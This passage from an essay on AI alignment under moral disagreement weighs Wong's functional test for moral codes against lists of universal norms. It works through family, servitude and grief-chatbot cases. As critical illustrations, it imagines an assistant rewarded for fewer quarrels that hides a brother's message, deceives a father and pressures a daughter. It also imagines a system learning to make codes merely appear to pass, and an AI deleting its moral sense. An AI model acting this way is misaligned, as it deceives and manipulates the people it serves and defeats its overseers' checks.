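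The rule works poorly when the people concerned have different codes. The daughter left home at eighteen and may have come to put independence first, while her father still puts family first. An assistant that adapts to its user will take her side because she is the one asking, without hearing from him. The same assistant would take his side if he asked whether he was right to expect her home.

The assistant also has to find out what her code is. A guess from her nationality or surname would often be wrong, especially if she learned her values from more than one tradition, as Wong did. The assistant could ask her, but she may not know, because people often discover which values they put first by having to make a choice like this one.

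### Settling it together

The fourth rule leaves the matter to a procedure that includes everyone affected, as in Kitcher's ideal conversation. For one family, the assistant might just suggest that the daughter, her brother and their father talk before anyone decides, and help each of them work out what they could accept. They might find that the father minds having strangers in the house more than he minds his daughter's absence, in which case her brother could cover the nights.

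A procedure can also settle how an assistant should treat millions of families. In 2020, Gabriel argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everybody else, so designers should look for a fair procedure for choosing AI's principles while people go on disagreeing. He borrowed John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people endorse the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. They need to agree only about AI, and can keep their own views on how to live.

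Each society could then apply its own principles of justice to the AI systems it uses. Gabriel thought this would work only up to a point, because some societies support oppressive practices, decent groups with different principles still come into conflict, and a global technology is hard to divide by country. So he looked for principles with worldwide support, and found that the best supported ones give the least guidance. Rights against violence and interference rule out some actions, but they do not tell a designer which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

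Gabriel's reasoning resembles the functional argument. He quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that morality lets "otherwise selfish individuals" gain from cooperation, and concludes that it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs. But he excludes oppressive codes by asking what free and equal people could agree to, while the functional test depends on how a code affects those who live by it. The two tests could give different results. People might agree on a principle because they are all wrong about its effects, or reject a foreign code that works well.

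Researchers have tried small procedures of this kind with AI. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which players of an economic game voted on ways to divide money. An AI system learned to predict the votes and designed a policy that won majorities among new players. In another project, a language model drafted a statement of a group's opinion and revised it using each member's criticisms.

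*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) warns that such systems can include many opinions and still leave the important decisions to their designers. It distinguishes pluralism in a system's outputs from pluralism in who decides how to frame the problem, what counts as evidence, how to combine opinions and who can appeal. In the daughter's case, a designer who frames every such question as "career or duty" rules out having her brother do the nights, however many families vote. Procedures are also slow, which is a problem when the father needs someone with him tonight.

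No single rule seems right for everything an assistant does. For personal advice, following the code of the people concerned is probably the best starting point, since it respects their priorities and gives them advice they can use. When their codes clash, the assistant can help them talk. A public procedure is a good way to set the thresholds and the defaults for users who have said nothing about their values, because these affect everyone. The permissive rule is still useful as an outer limit, which would have stopped the reply about what women are for.

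### A filter and not a goal

If morality exists to promote cooperation, it may seem simpler to tell an AI system to maximise cooperation or minimise conflict. Much of AI already works by maximising something. In reinforcement learning, a system learns whichever actions earn the most reward. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes the view that moral good and evil are just further goals that a designer can add to the reward.

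Suppose the family lets an assistant handle its messages, and the assistant's designers reward it for reducing quarrels. If the brother writes that he will not pay for a carer, the assistant could leave that sentence out. It could tell the father that his daughter is coming soon, which is what he wants to hear. It might learn that she gives way more easily than her brother, and put all the pressure on her. Each of these would reduce quarrels, and the family would have no way of knowing why. A more powerful system could calm a whole country by keeping discontented people from finding one another.

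The same thing can happen with more attractive goals than peace. Gabriel points out that blaming an innocent person could serve a society's collective interest if it averted violence, but that it would still be wrong for an AI system to do so. Laukkonen and colleagues, who want AI to help people flourish, warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. They think a system that did so could steer people toward a narrow set of values while presenting this as kindness.

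Using the tests as a filter avoids much of this. The tests cover how people come to cooperate as well as how much they do, so a code that lets helpers deceive the people they help fails even if it brings peace. A code that passes gets no extra credit for doing better on the tests. People also apply the tests to codes beforehand, so the assistant in the family's messages never has to count quarrels.

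The protection is incomplete. If a company rewarded its system for producing codes that appeared to pass, the system could learn to make them look good, and the same problem would arise earlier, when the system writes the codes. The people who judge the codes should therefore not rely on the system's own account of them, and should include some of those who would live with the result.

### Human motives and machines

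Wong's constraints rest on facts about human beings, such as their self-interest and their need for steady care in childhood. An AI assistant does not fall behind on its own work when it helps somebody, and it had no childhood. A code that suited AI systems might not need reciprocity or families.

So the test must measure how well a code works for the people who live with the AI system, regardless of what the system itself needs. This settles whose code is at stake, but it creates another gap. The family-first code covers what a daughter owes her father, but the assistant needs to know what an adviser owes someone in her position.

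*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) may help here because it explains norms by the functions that relationships serve, such as care or exchange. An intimate remark that is welcome between lovers is objectionable from a boss because the two relationships serve different functions. The paper considers how far this explanation extends to relationships between people and AI, whose capacities for cooperation differ. On this approach, each adequate code would need rules for helpers and advisers. One of the codes in the daughter's case already has a rule of this kind, which forbids pressing an adult to give up her work.

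A harder question is whether an advanced AI system would have any reason of its own to keep such a code. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers the possibility that it would, because some norms are stable solutions for any beings who need to cooperate. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both have to swim, and AI systems might arrive at something like human morality in a similar way. But she adds the condition that cooperation must remain to everyone's advantage. An AI system that could rewrite itself might delete its moral sense once it no longer needed people.

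Sekatskaya thinks this is not inevitable. She imagines a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. Nearly all of us would refuse it, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. An AI system that cared about people might refuse to change itself for the same reason.

If she is right, our protection comes from the system's present values rather than from the function of morality. A system that no longer needed people could relate to us as we would relate to Hume's creatures, who are too weak to resist. Developers may be able to use the functional argument to decide which values to give an AI system, but the argument gives a system that powerful no reason to keep them.

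### Values that change

A developer who wrote down today's adequate codes and trained every system on them might make today's mistakes permanent. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried in *ProgressGym* that AI systems would learn the moral blind spots of their own time and pass them back to their users. They wanted systems to learn from how moral views have changed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of each century.

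Their framework sets AI systems three tasks: keeping up with values as they change from century to century, predicting how they will change, and influencing a simulated population without holding back changes in its values. To compare values, Qiu and colleagues ask each model questions and summarise its answers as 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gives one moral rule over another. In the last two tasks, a system or population scores higher the closer its values come to those of later centuries.

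This treats later values as better. If people became crueller than their grandparents, the score could not show it, though Kitcher's comparison of problems solved and problems caused could. The texts are also almost all in English, so a system trained on them would learn the moral history of one part of the world. The worry behind the project is still a good one, and it gives developers a reason to reopen the thresholds from time to time and to let people who live by a rejected code argue that it should pass.

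### Written values and steady conduct

AI companies already write down the values they want their systems to have. Anthropic trains its models with a written constitution, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. Laukkonen and colleagues say that in the constitutional method, a model criticises its own answers against explicit principles, which produces material for further training. They describe model specifications as setting out guidelines for behaviour.

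Much of this work aims at systems that are helpful, honest and harmless, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* calls a de facto standard. All three acceptable replies to the daughter could meet that standard. *The Specification Trap* points out that a model has to weigh values against one another when it applies written principles to particular cases. A company could address this openly by stating in its document which codes the system may draw on and how it should choose among them.

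Any such document assumes that a system can keep to a code once it has one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) tested this with nine language models acting as agents in three invented jobs. In the first, the agent monitors a chemical plant and detects a leak, but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In the second, it must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it works for a financial company and must decide whether to answer a question about data or just link to the privacy policy.

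The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same facts, and at five levels of seriousness. They also made versions with extra information that left one choice clearly right. Each model went through 10,500 trials, for a total of 94,500. The researchers measured whether a model's choices stayed the same when only the wording changed, moved in one direction as the scenario became more serious, and were not random. They did not say which choice was correct in the open dilemmas, but when one option was clearly right, they checked whether the model took it.

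The measure for coin tosses is roughly 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of trials in which the model takes a given action. A model that acts half the time scores 0, and one that acts nine times in ten scores 0.64. On the privacy question, six of the nine models scored below 0.2. Changes of wording moved a model's rate of choosing an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. When the researchers combined the four measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.53 and 0.75. A good result in one job did not predict a good result in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

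Three scripted scenarios with one yes-or-no decision each are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. But inconsistency of this kind would undermine any rule for using a set of codes. An AI might tell the daughter that she should go home if she wrote "my father" and that she should stay if she wrote "Dad". Under the permissive rule, nobody would notice the inconsistency, because some adequate code permits each answer.

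A steady model can still have the wrong code. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details, while Kimi K2.6 withheld them 85 to 90 percent of the time, which was the preferred response under its instructions. Their steadiness scores were nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. A model that told every daughter to serve her father, however she worded the question, would look just as steady.

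## Whether the bound does better than a list of universal norms

Judging whole moral codes is slow, and people will dispute the verdicts. A developer might reasonably prefer a short list of norms that nearly every society already accepts, such as returning favours and not stealing. If a user asks whether to repay a cousin who has forgotten a loan, an assistant with that list can say yes at once, and few people anywhere would object. The functional test would give the same answer after much more reasoning.

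### Seven norms in sixty societies

Anthropologists have gathered a good deal of evidence for such a list. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for seven norms in written accounts of 60 societies. They took the norms from game theory, which distinguishes several problems that people can solve by cooperating, and predicted that people everywhere would praise the behaviour that solves each one. Relatives do well to help one another, members of a group need to coordinate, and people who trade favours need to know they will get something back. When people want the same thing, they can avoid a damaging fight by showing their strength, deferring to someone stronger, dividing the thing or leaving it with whoever had it first.

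The 60 societies come from a standard sample that covers six regions of the world. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of description, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three then resolved all their disagreements by discussion.

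People approved of the behaviour in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Even so, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed respect for property.

Curry and colleagues found an average of 4.4 of the seven norms per society, and found fair division in only nine societies. They think gaps in the record explain much of this, since they found more of the norms in societies with more paragraphs about them. They also counted a division as fair only if it settled or prevented a dispute, which left out plenty of praise for sharing. These explanations are sensible, but they mean the case for universality depends more on the lack of counterexamples than on finding each norm in each society. The near-perfect score is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because merely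 mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies. They built a dictionary for each norm, with entries such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and had a computer count those entries in 9,653 paragraphs. They again found most of the norms in most societies, with small differences between regions.

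| Norm | Share of 60 societies, read by people | Estimated share of 256 societies, read by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 78% | 80% |
| Help your group | 73% | 90% |
| Return favours and injuries | 72% | 74% |
| Be brave | 53% | 81% (includes generosity) |
| Respect superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Divide disputed goods fairly | 15% | 47% |
| Respect property | 90% | 78% |

The machine's estimates are mostly too high. When Alfano and colleagues compared its results with the earlier readings, it had flagged 110 of the 138 paragraphs about family values, but also 469 that were not about them. It also doesn't distinguish praise from blame, since a sentence that condemns helping one's family contains the same words as one that recommends it. The larger study covers many more societies, but it doesn't make the original finding much more certain.

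### A list, a functional argument and a mixture

Curry and colleagues derived their list of seven norms from a theory of cooperation, so the list is not a complete alternative to the functional test. They cite Wong's work as an example of the middle way they want between rigid absolutism and "anything goes". They had the impression that societies shared the seven norms but ranked them differently, with family above group in some places and below it in others. In a comment published with their paper, Wong replied that pluralism may be the most viable conclusion.

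The bound and the list still differ in what qualifies a norm for inclusion. A norm belongs on the list if societies approve of it, but to include it in the bound, Wong has to show that no code could serve morality's function without it.

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* argues mainly from function, but the function is human survival rather than cooperation. It defends its five values, from survival to truth, by arguing that their opposites lead to absurdity. For example, if people valued extinction and acted on it, nobody would be left to value anything. The paper also cites Aristotle, Confucius and the United Nations' development goals, but the argument would work without them.

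The argument shows that humanity has to pursue all five values to some extent, but not that every person has a claim to them. A species can survive for a very long time with many of its members in misery, and the paper itself presents the five as values for groups, not individuals.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose combining a fixed minimum standard with local values. An AI system should be competent, and it should be accurate, honest and lawful in how it helps. Beyond that, it can adapt to local values, for instance about how far old people should rely on their families. Kazeev and Phan don't want developers to align AI with the preferences people reveal in practice, because people reward flattery and often put up with bribery.

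They defend the floor partly by saying that people want these qualities in an AI when they think about it, which resembles the case for a list. They also make a functional argument that accurate information, honest dealing and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. The functional argument may not give everyone a reason to accept the floor. A corrupt official, for example, may do very well out of unpredictable rules, so he has a reason to accept the floor only if he shares the aspiration.

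### Abusive masters and hereditary servants

Suppose a nineteen-year-old apprentice asks an assistant whether he should keep obeying a master who beats him. Respect for superiors is one of the seven norms, and the researchers defined it to include obedience to people higher in a hierarchy. An assistant that relied on this norm alone would tell him to obey.

Curry and colleagues reply that people approve of disobedience when it serves some larger form of cooperation, as when an employee defies her boss to report a crime. But this principle doesn't clearly justify the apprentice's leaving if his workshop runs well and nobody else would benefit. The principle also isn't one of the seven norms. They decide when respect should give way by asking whether an act promotes cooperation, which is a question about function.

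Wong's constraints address the apprentice's case more directly. An adequate code has to help people become capable of running their own lives, and a code that requires a young man to submit to beatings will probably make him less capable of that. He may still owe his master punctuality and honest work, so the constraints count against unconditional obedience but not against all of the master's authority.

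Hereditary servitude is a harder case. In a hypothetical valley, some families have served others by birth for two centuries, and the arrangement is stable. The lords care for their relatives, fight bravely, respect one another's land and protect the servants in return for their labour. They could honour all seven norms. Curry and colleagues note that nearly all the societies they studied had property rights but differed in who could own what, and that people could sometimes own "each other".

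In *Same duties, different motives*, Breakey (2018) finds a similar limit in a shorter list of duties: not to harm people, to be honest, to cooperate and to help those in need. He concedes that moral codes have routinely allowed people to mistreat foreigners, slaves, unbelievers and women, so the codes may agree only on how people should treat their peers. He suspects this concession goes too far, because many old codes made no general exception for outsiders. But including a norm against theft on the list does not help servants if the norm protects only lords.

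The valley would also satisfy a minimal reading of the five foundational values, since its people survive, raise children, keep order, teach the young and know enough about farming. Kazeev and Phan expect their floor to keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation, but this is less certain than they suppose. They define lawfulness as the predictable and impersonal application of rules, and a law of hereditary service could be predictable. If "impersonal" means that birth must not affect a person's legal position, the floor excludes the valley's code, but it then contains a principle of equality as well as a standard that outsiders can measure.

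The functional test can reliably exclude the valley's code only if we add the moral premise that a code must serve its function for everyone who lives under it. Someone who prefers a list could add a similar premise, that the seven norms protect every person, and seizing a servant's labour would then look much like theft. Because the added premise is what rules out servitude in both cases, the bound has only a small advantage. Anyone who uses it has to say for whom a code must work, whereas a person can write a list of norms without noticing that question.

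### A dead mother's replica and a tormented cat

A company offers a chatbot that imitates a woman who has died, using her messages and recordings. Her daughter wants to talk to it every evening. Her son finds it unbearable and wants it deleted. The company keeps the data. No tradition has a settled norm about who should control such a chatbot.

The closest older question is how to treat the dead. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another comment on Curry and colleagues' paper, asks whether any culture is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's body, and doubts that cooperation explains everything people moralise. Curry and colleagues reply that rules about disposing of corpses deal partly with the risk of infection. That explanation doesn't apply here, because a chatbot carries no such risk. The norms of family loyalty and respect for parents do apply, but the daughter and the son can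 both appeal to them.

The functional test is more useful because people can apply it to an untried rule. The following verdicts are inferences from Wong's constraints. A rule would fail if it let the company tell the daughter, through the replica, that her mother would have wanted her to buy the premium plan, because the company would be using a falsehood to get her to agree. A rule that let the son settle family quarrels by announcing new instructions from their mother would fail for the same reason. Several rules would pass, such as one that left control to a person the mother had named, or one that required both children to agree. The bound narrows the choice, but the family or the legislature still has to make it. The honesty requirement in Kazeev and Phan's floor would also stop the replica from claiming to be the mother, and a developer could apply it with less argument than the functional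 test.

The bound does worst on cruelty to animals, because neither the need for cooperation nor the added premise about people protects animals. If a boy asks for help tormenting a cat for a video, the bound gives the assistant no reason to refuse.

The seven norms don't mention animals either, and Breakey treats duties to them as an addition that only some moralities make. Two other commentators on Curry and colleagues' paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, cite the norm in India against killing cows as unrelated to cooperation. Curry and colleagues answer that people may see cows as members of the family, or feel grateful for what cows provide. Even if those attitudes protect cows, they would not protect a stray cat that nobody is grateful to.

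*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* admits that in its theory, other creatures matter only for their use to humans. It suggests extending the theory by giving each species its own basic values, typically survival and reproduction. But people who breed dogs for fighting make sure the dogs survive and reproduce, so these values don't explain what is wrong with the practice.

A longer list could do better. If researchers found that most societies condemn tormenting animals, a developer could add a norm against it without having to show that the norm helps people cooperate. Lists therefore have the advantage of being able to include moral concerns that the functional argument cannot explain.

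### What a developer needs from a target

A developer will want a target for an AI's values to do more than give good verdicts on hard cases. The target should give definite answers, and other people should be able to check whether a system meets it. It should not rely too heavily on biased evidence. People in different cultures should be able to accept it, and it should leave room for moral views to improve.

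Neither approach gives definite answers when values conflict. Besides the Chuuk case, the ethnographies contained 18 examples of conflict among the seven norms, half of them between family and group. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a norm was present, not how strongly people held it or how they resolved such conflicts. A woman therefore can't use their list to decide whether to report her brother for stealing from the village fund. The bound doesn't settle her case either, because it allows several adequate codes, and the developer needs a further rule for choosing among them.

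It is much easier to check an AI against a list of norms than against the functional test. A tester can write two hundred questions about debts, theft and promises and count how often the assistant gives the expected answer. Parts of Kazeev and Phan's floor are easier still to check, because a tester can compare an AI's forecasts with what happened, or its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. The functional test requires people to predict how a whole code would affect those who live by it, and the evidence may take years to arrive. But a list is harder to use when its norms are vague. In the 60-society study, readers initially disagreed often about which paragraphs showed fair division, largely because the third reader had counted ordinary sharing.

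The evidence for universal norms is biased in several ways. Alfano and colleagues point out that their archive consists mostly of descriptions in English of other people's morals, and that it does not let them compare men with women, or rich with poor, within a society. An ethnographer who talked mainly to chiefs could easily report that everyone valued respect for chiefs. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and cooperation, adds that databases of this kind suffer from systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding. The functional test has the same problem, because it also depends on evidence from psychology and anthropology. But it gives researchers a reason to look for missing testimony, such as that of servants, because their experience bears directly on whether a code works for everyone.

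People in different cultures can more easily accept a list because they don't have to agree on the reasons for it. Breakey recalls Jacques Maritain's summary that the philosophers who advised on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed about the rights "on condition no one asks us why". A devout family that rejects Wong's naturalism can still accept that people should keep promises. But people agree partly because the norms are vague, and they agree less as the norms become more specific. The foundational values have the same strength and weakness, since their defence lets each society interpret them but doesn't settle whether AI could satisfy people whose interpretations conflict.

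Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of their floor comes from a particular tradition. They reply that each part of the floor can be checked against an external standard, as accuracy can be checked against reality, while views about gender roles can be checked only against what people think. This reply is persuasive for accuracy, but less so for the choice of these four standards over kindness or loyalty, because no measurement can settle which standards should form the floor.

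A list of what societies approve of is a poor guide to moral change. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and the figure is above half in some countries. A survey a few centuries ago might well have found no universal norm against slavery, and systems trained on the resulting list would not have helped the first abolitionists. The bound leaves more room for change because new evidence about a moral code's effects can show that the code fails the test, even if everyone used to approve of it. This won't happen automatically, since the people applying the test may share the error.

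### Who decides which codes pass

The functional test requires somebody to judge moral codes, which gives the judges power over people they may never meet. Suppose a panel appointed by an American company decides that a code fails if parents have a large say in whom their children marry. Families in many countries would then have assistants that no longer gave advice from within the families' own morality, although nobody had consulted them. The panel might be right about some of these families and badly wrong about others.

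Making a list also involves judgment, because someone has to choose which norms to look for and what counts as an instance. Curry and colleagues did both, but they were judging what a paragraph meant, and another reader could judge the same paragraph again. The judges of a bound have to decide how much independence is enough for effective agency. That is partly a moral question, so they have more room to favour the way of life they grew up with.

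The objection has less force against a bound than against a single target. Judges who only exclude some codes leave people free to live by any of the rest, while someone who chose one ranking of values for every assistant would be deciding for everyone. It also does not show that developers can avoid judging codes. A company that lets its assistant advise people by whatever code they bring has judged every code acceptable, including the valley's.

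Developers can limit the judges' power. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Laukkonen and colleagues want many centres of oversight so that no institution becomes a "moral chokepoint". These suggestions would let the families who arrange marriages contest the ruling or turn to another body.

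But a challenge only helps people who can make one. If the valley's lords speak for the valley, they will ask the panel to restore their code, and the servants may never hear that a panel exists. Kazeev and Phan warn that a negotiation among people with objectionable values can end up endorsing those values. It would be sensible to let many bodies decide how to rank values such as family and independence, but keep the minimum thresholds the same for all. The panel that sets the thresholds should hear separately from the people ranked lowest by any code it examines. This proposal is an inference from the objection, and it reduces the judges' discretion without removing it.

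### The list as evidence and the function as the test

A developer can use both the list and the function. Breakey argues that people in different traditions perform much the same duties for very different reasons. One person keeps a contract because God requires it, another out of honour and another from sympathy. He thinks this pattern favours functional theories of morality. If the duties help solve problems that every society has, we would expect societies to keep them whatever reasons they give.

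On this approach, the fact that a norm is widespread is evidence that moral codes need it, and the functional test then determines whether they do. This gives rather different results for the seven norms, though these results are also inferences. Reciprocity is well supported, because it is common and Wong has an independent argument that cooperation breaks down without it. Care for one's family is also well supported, since children need adults who stay with them. Respect for superiors passes the test only in a limited form, and respect for property passes only if people cannot be property.

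Bravery probably isn't a universal constraint. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who reported that the !Kung attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. If the !Kung live together without admiring warriors, a moral code can serve its function without valuing bravery in fighting.

The evidence can also count against a functional claim. Wong holds that every adequate code must value accommodation between people who disagree. The closest behaviour in the 60-society study was willingness to negotiate and compromise, which the researchers included under fairness, a norm they found in only nine societies. This doesn't refute Wong, because accommodation is broader than compromise over disputed goods and the record has many gaps, but it gives him a reason to look for societies that have lasted without accommodation.

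Using Curry and colleagues' results to show that cooperation is the whole function of morality risks circularity, because they looked only for norms that a theory of cooperation predicts. The results do provide some support, because they could have found societies that condemned these kinds of behaviour but found none. But Bloom points out that the theory also implies that people don't moralise things unrelated to cooperation, and they seem to do so all the time, especially about sex. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review, similarly objects that the theory neglects disgust and ideas of purity. A catalogue of norms compiled without a theory in mind would be better evidence about function. It might also include norms, perhaps about animals, that developers should keep even though they have nothing to do with cooperation.

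A developer could use the list to flag proposed codes that lack a very common norm. Reviewers would then ask what the people who follow the code do instead. They would accept the !Kung's code and probably reject one with no form of reciprocity. This would save some work, but it would not flag the valley's code, because the lords there observe every norm on the list. Reviewers would still have to ask how each code treats the people with the least power to complain about it.
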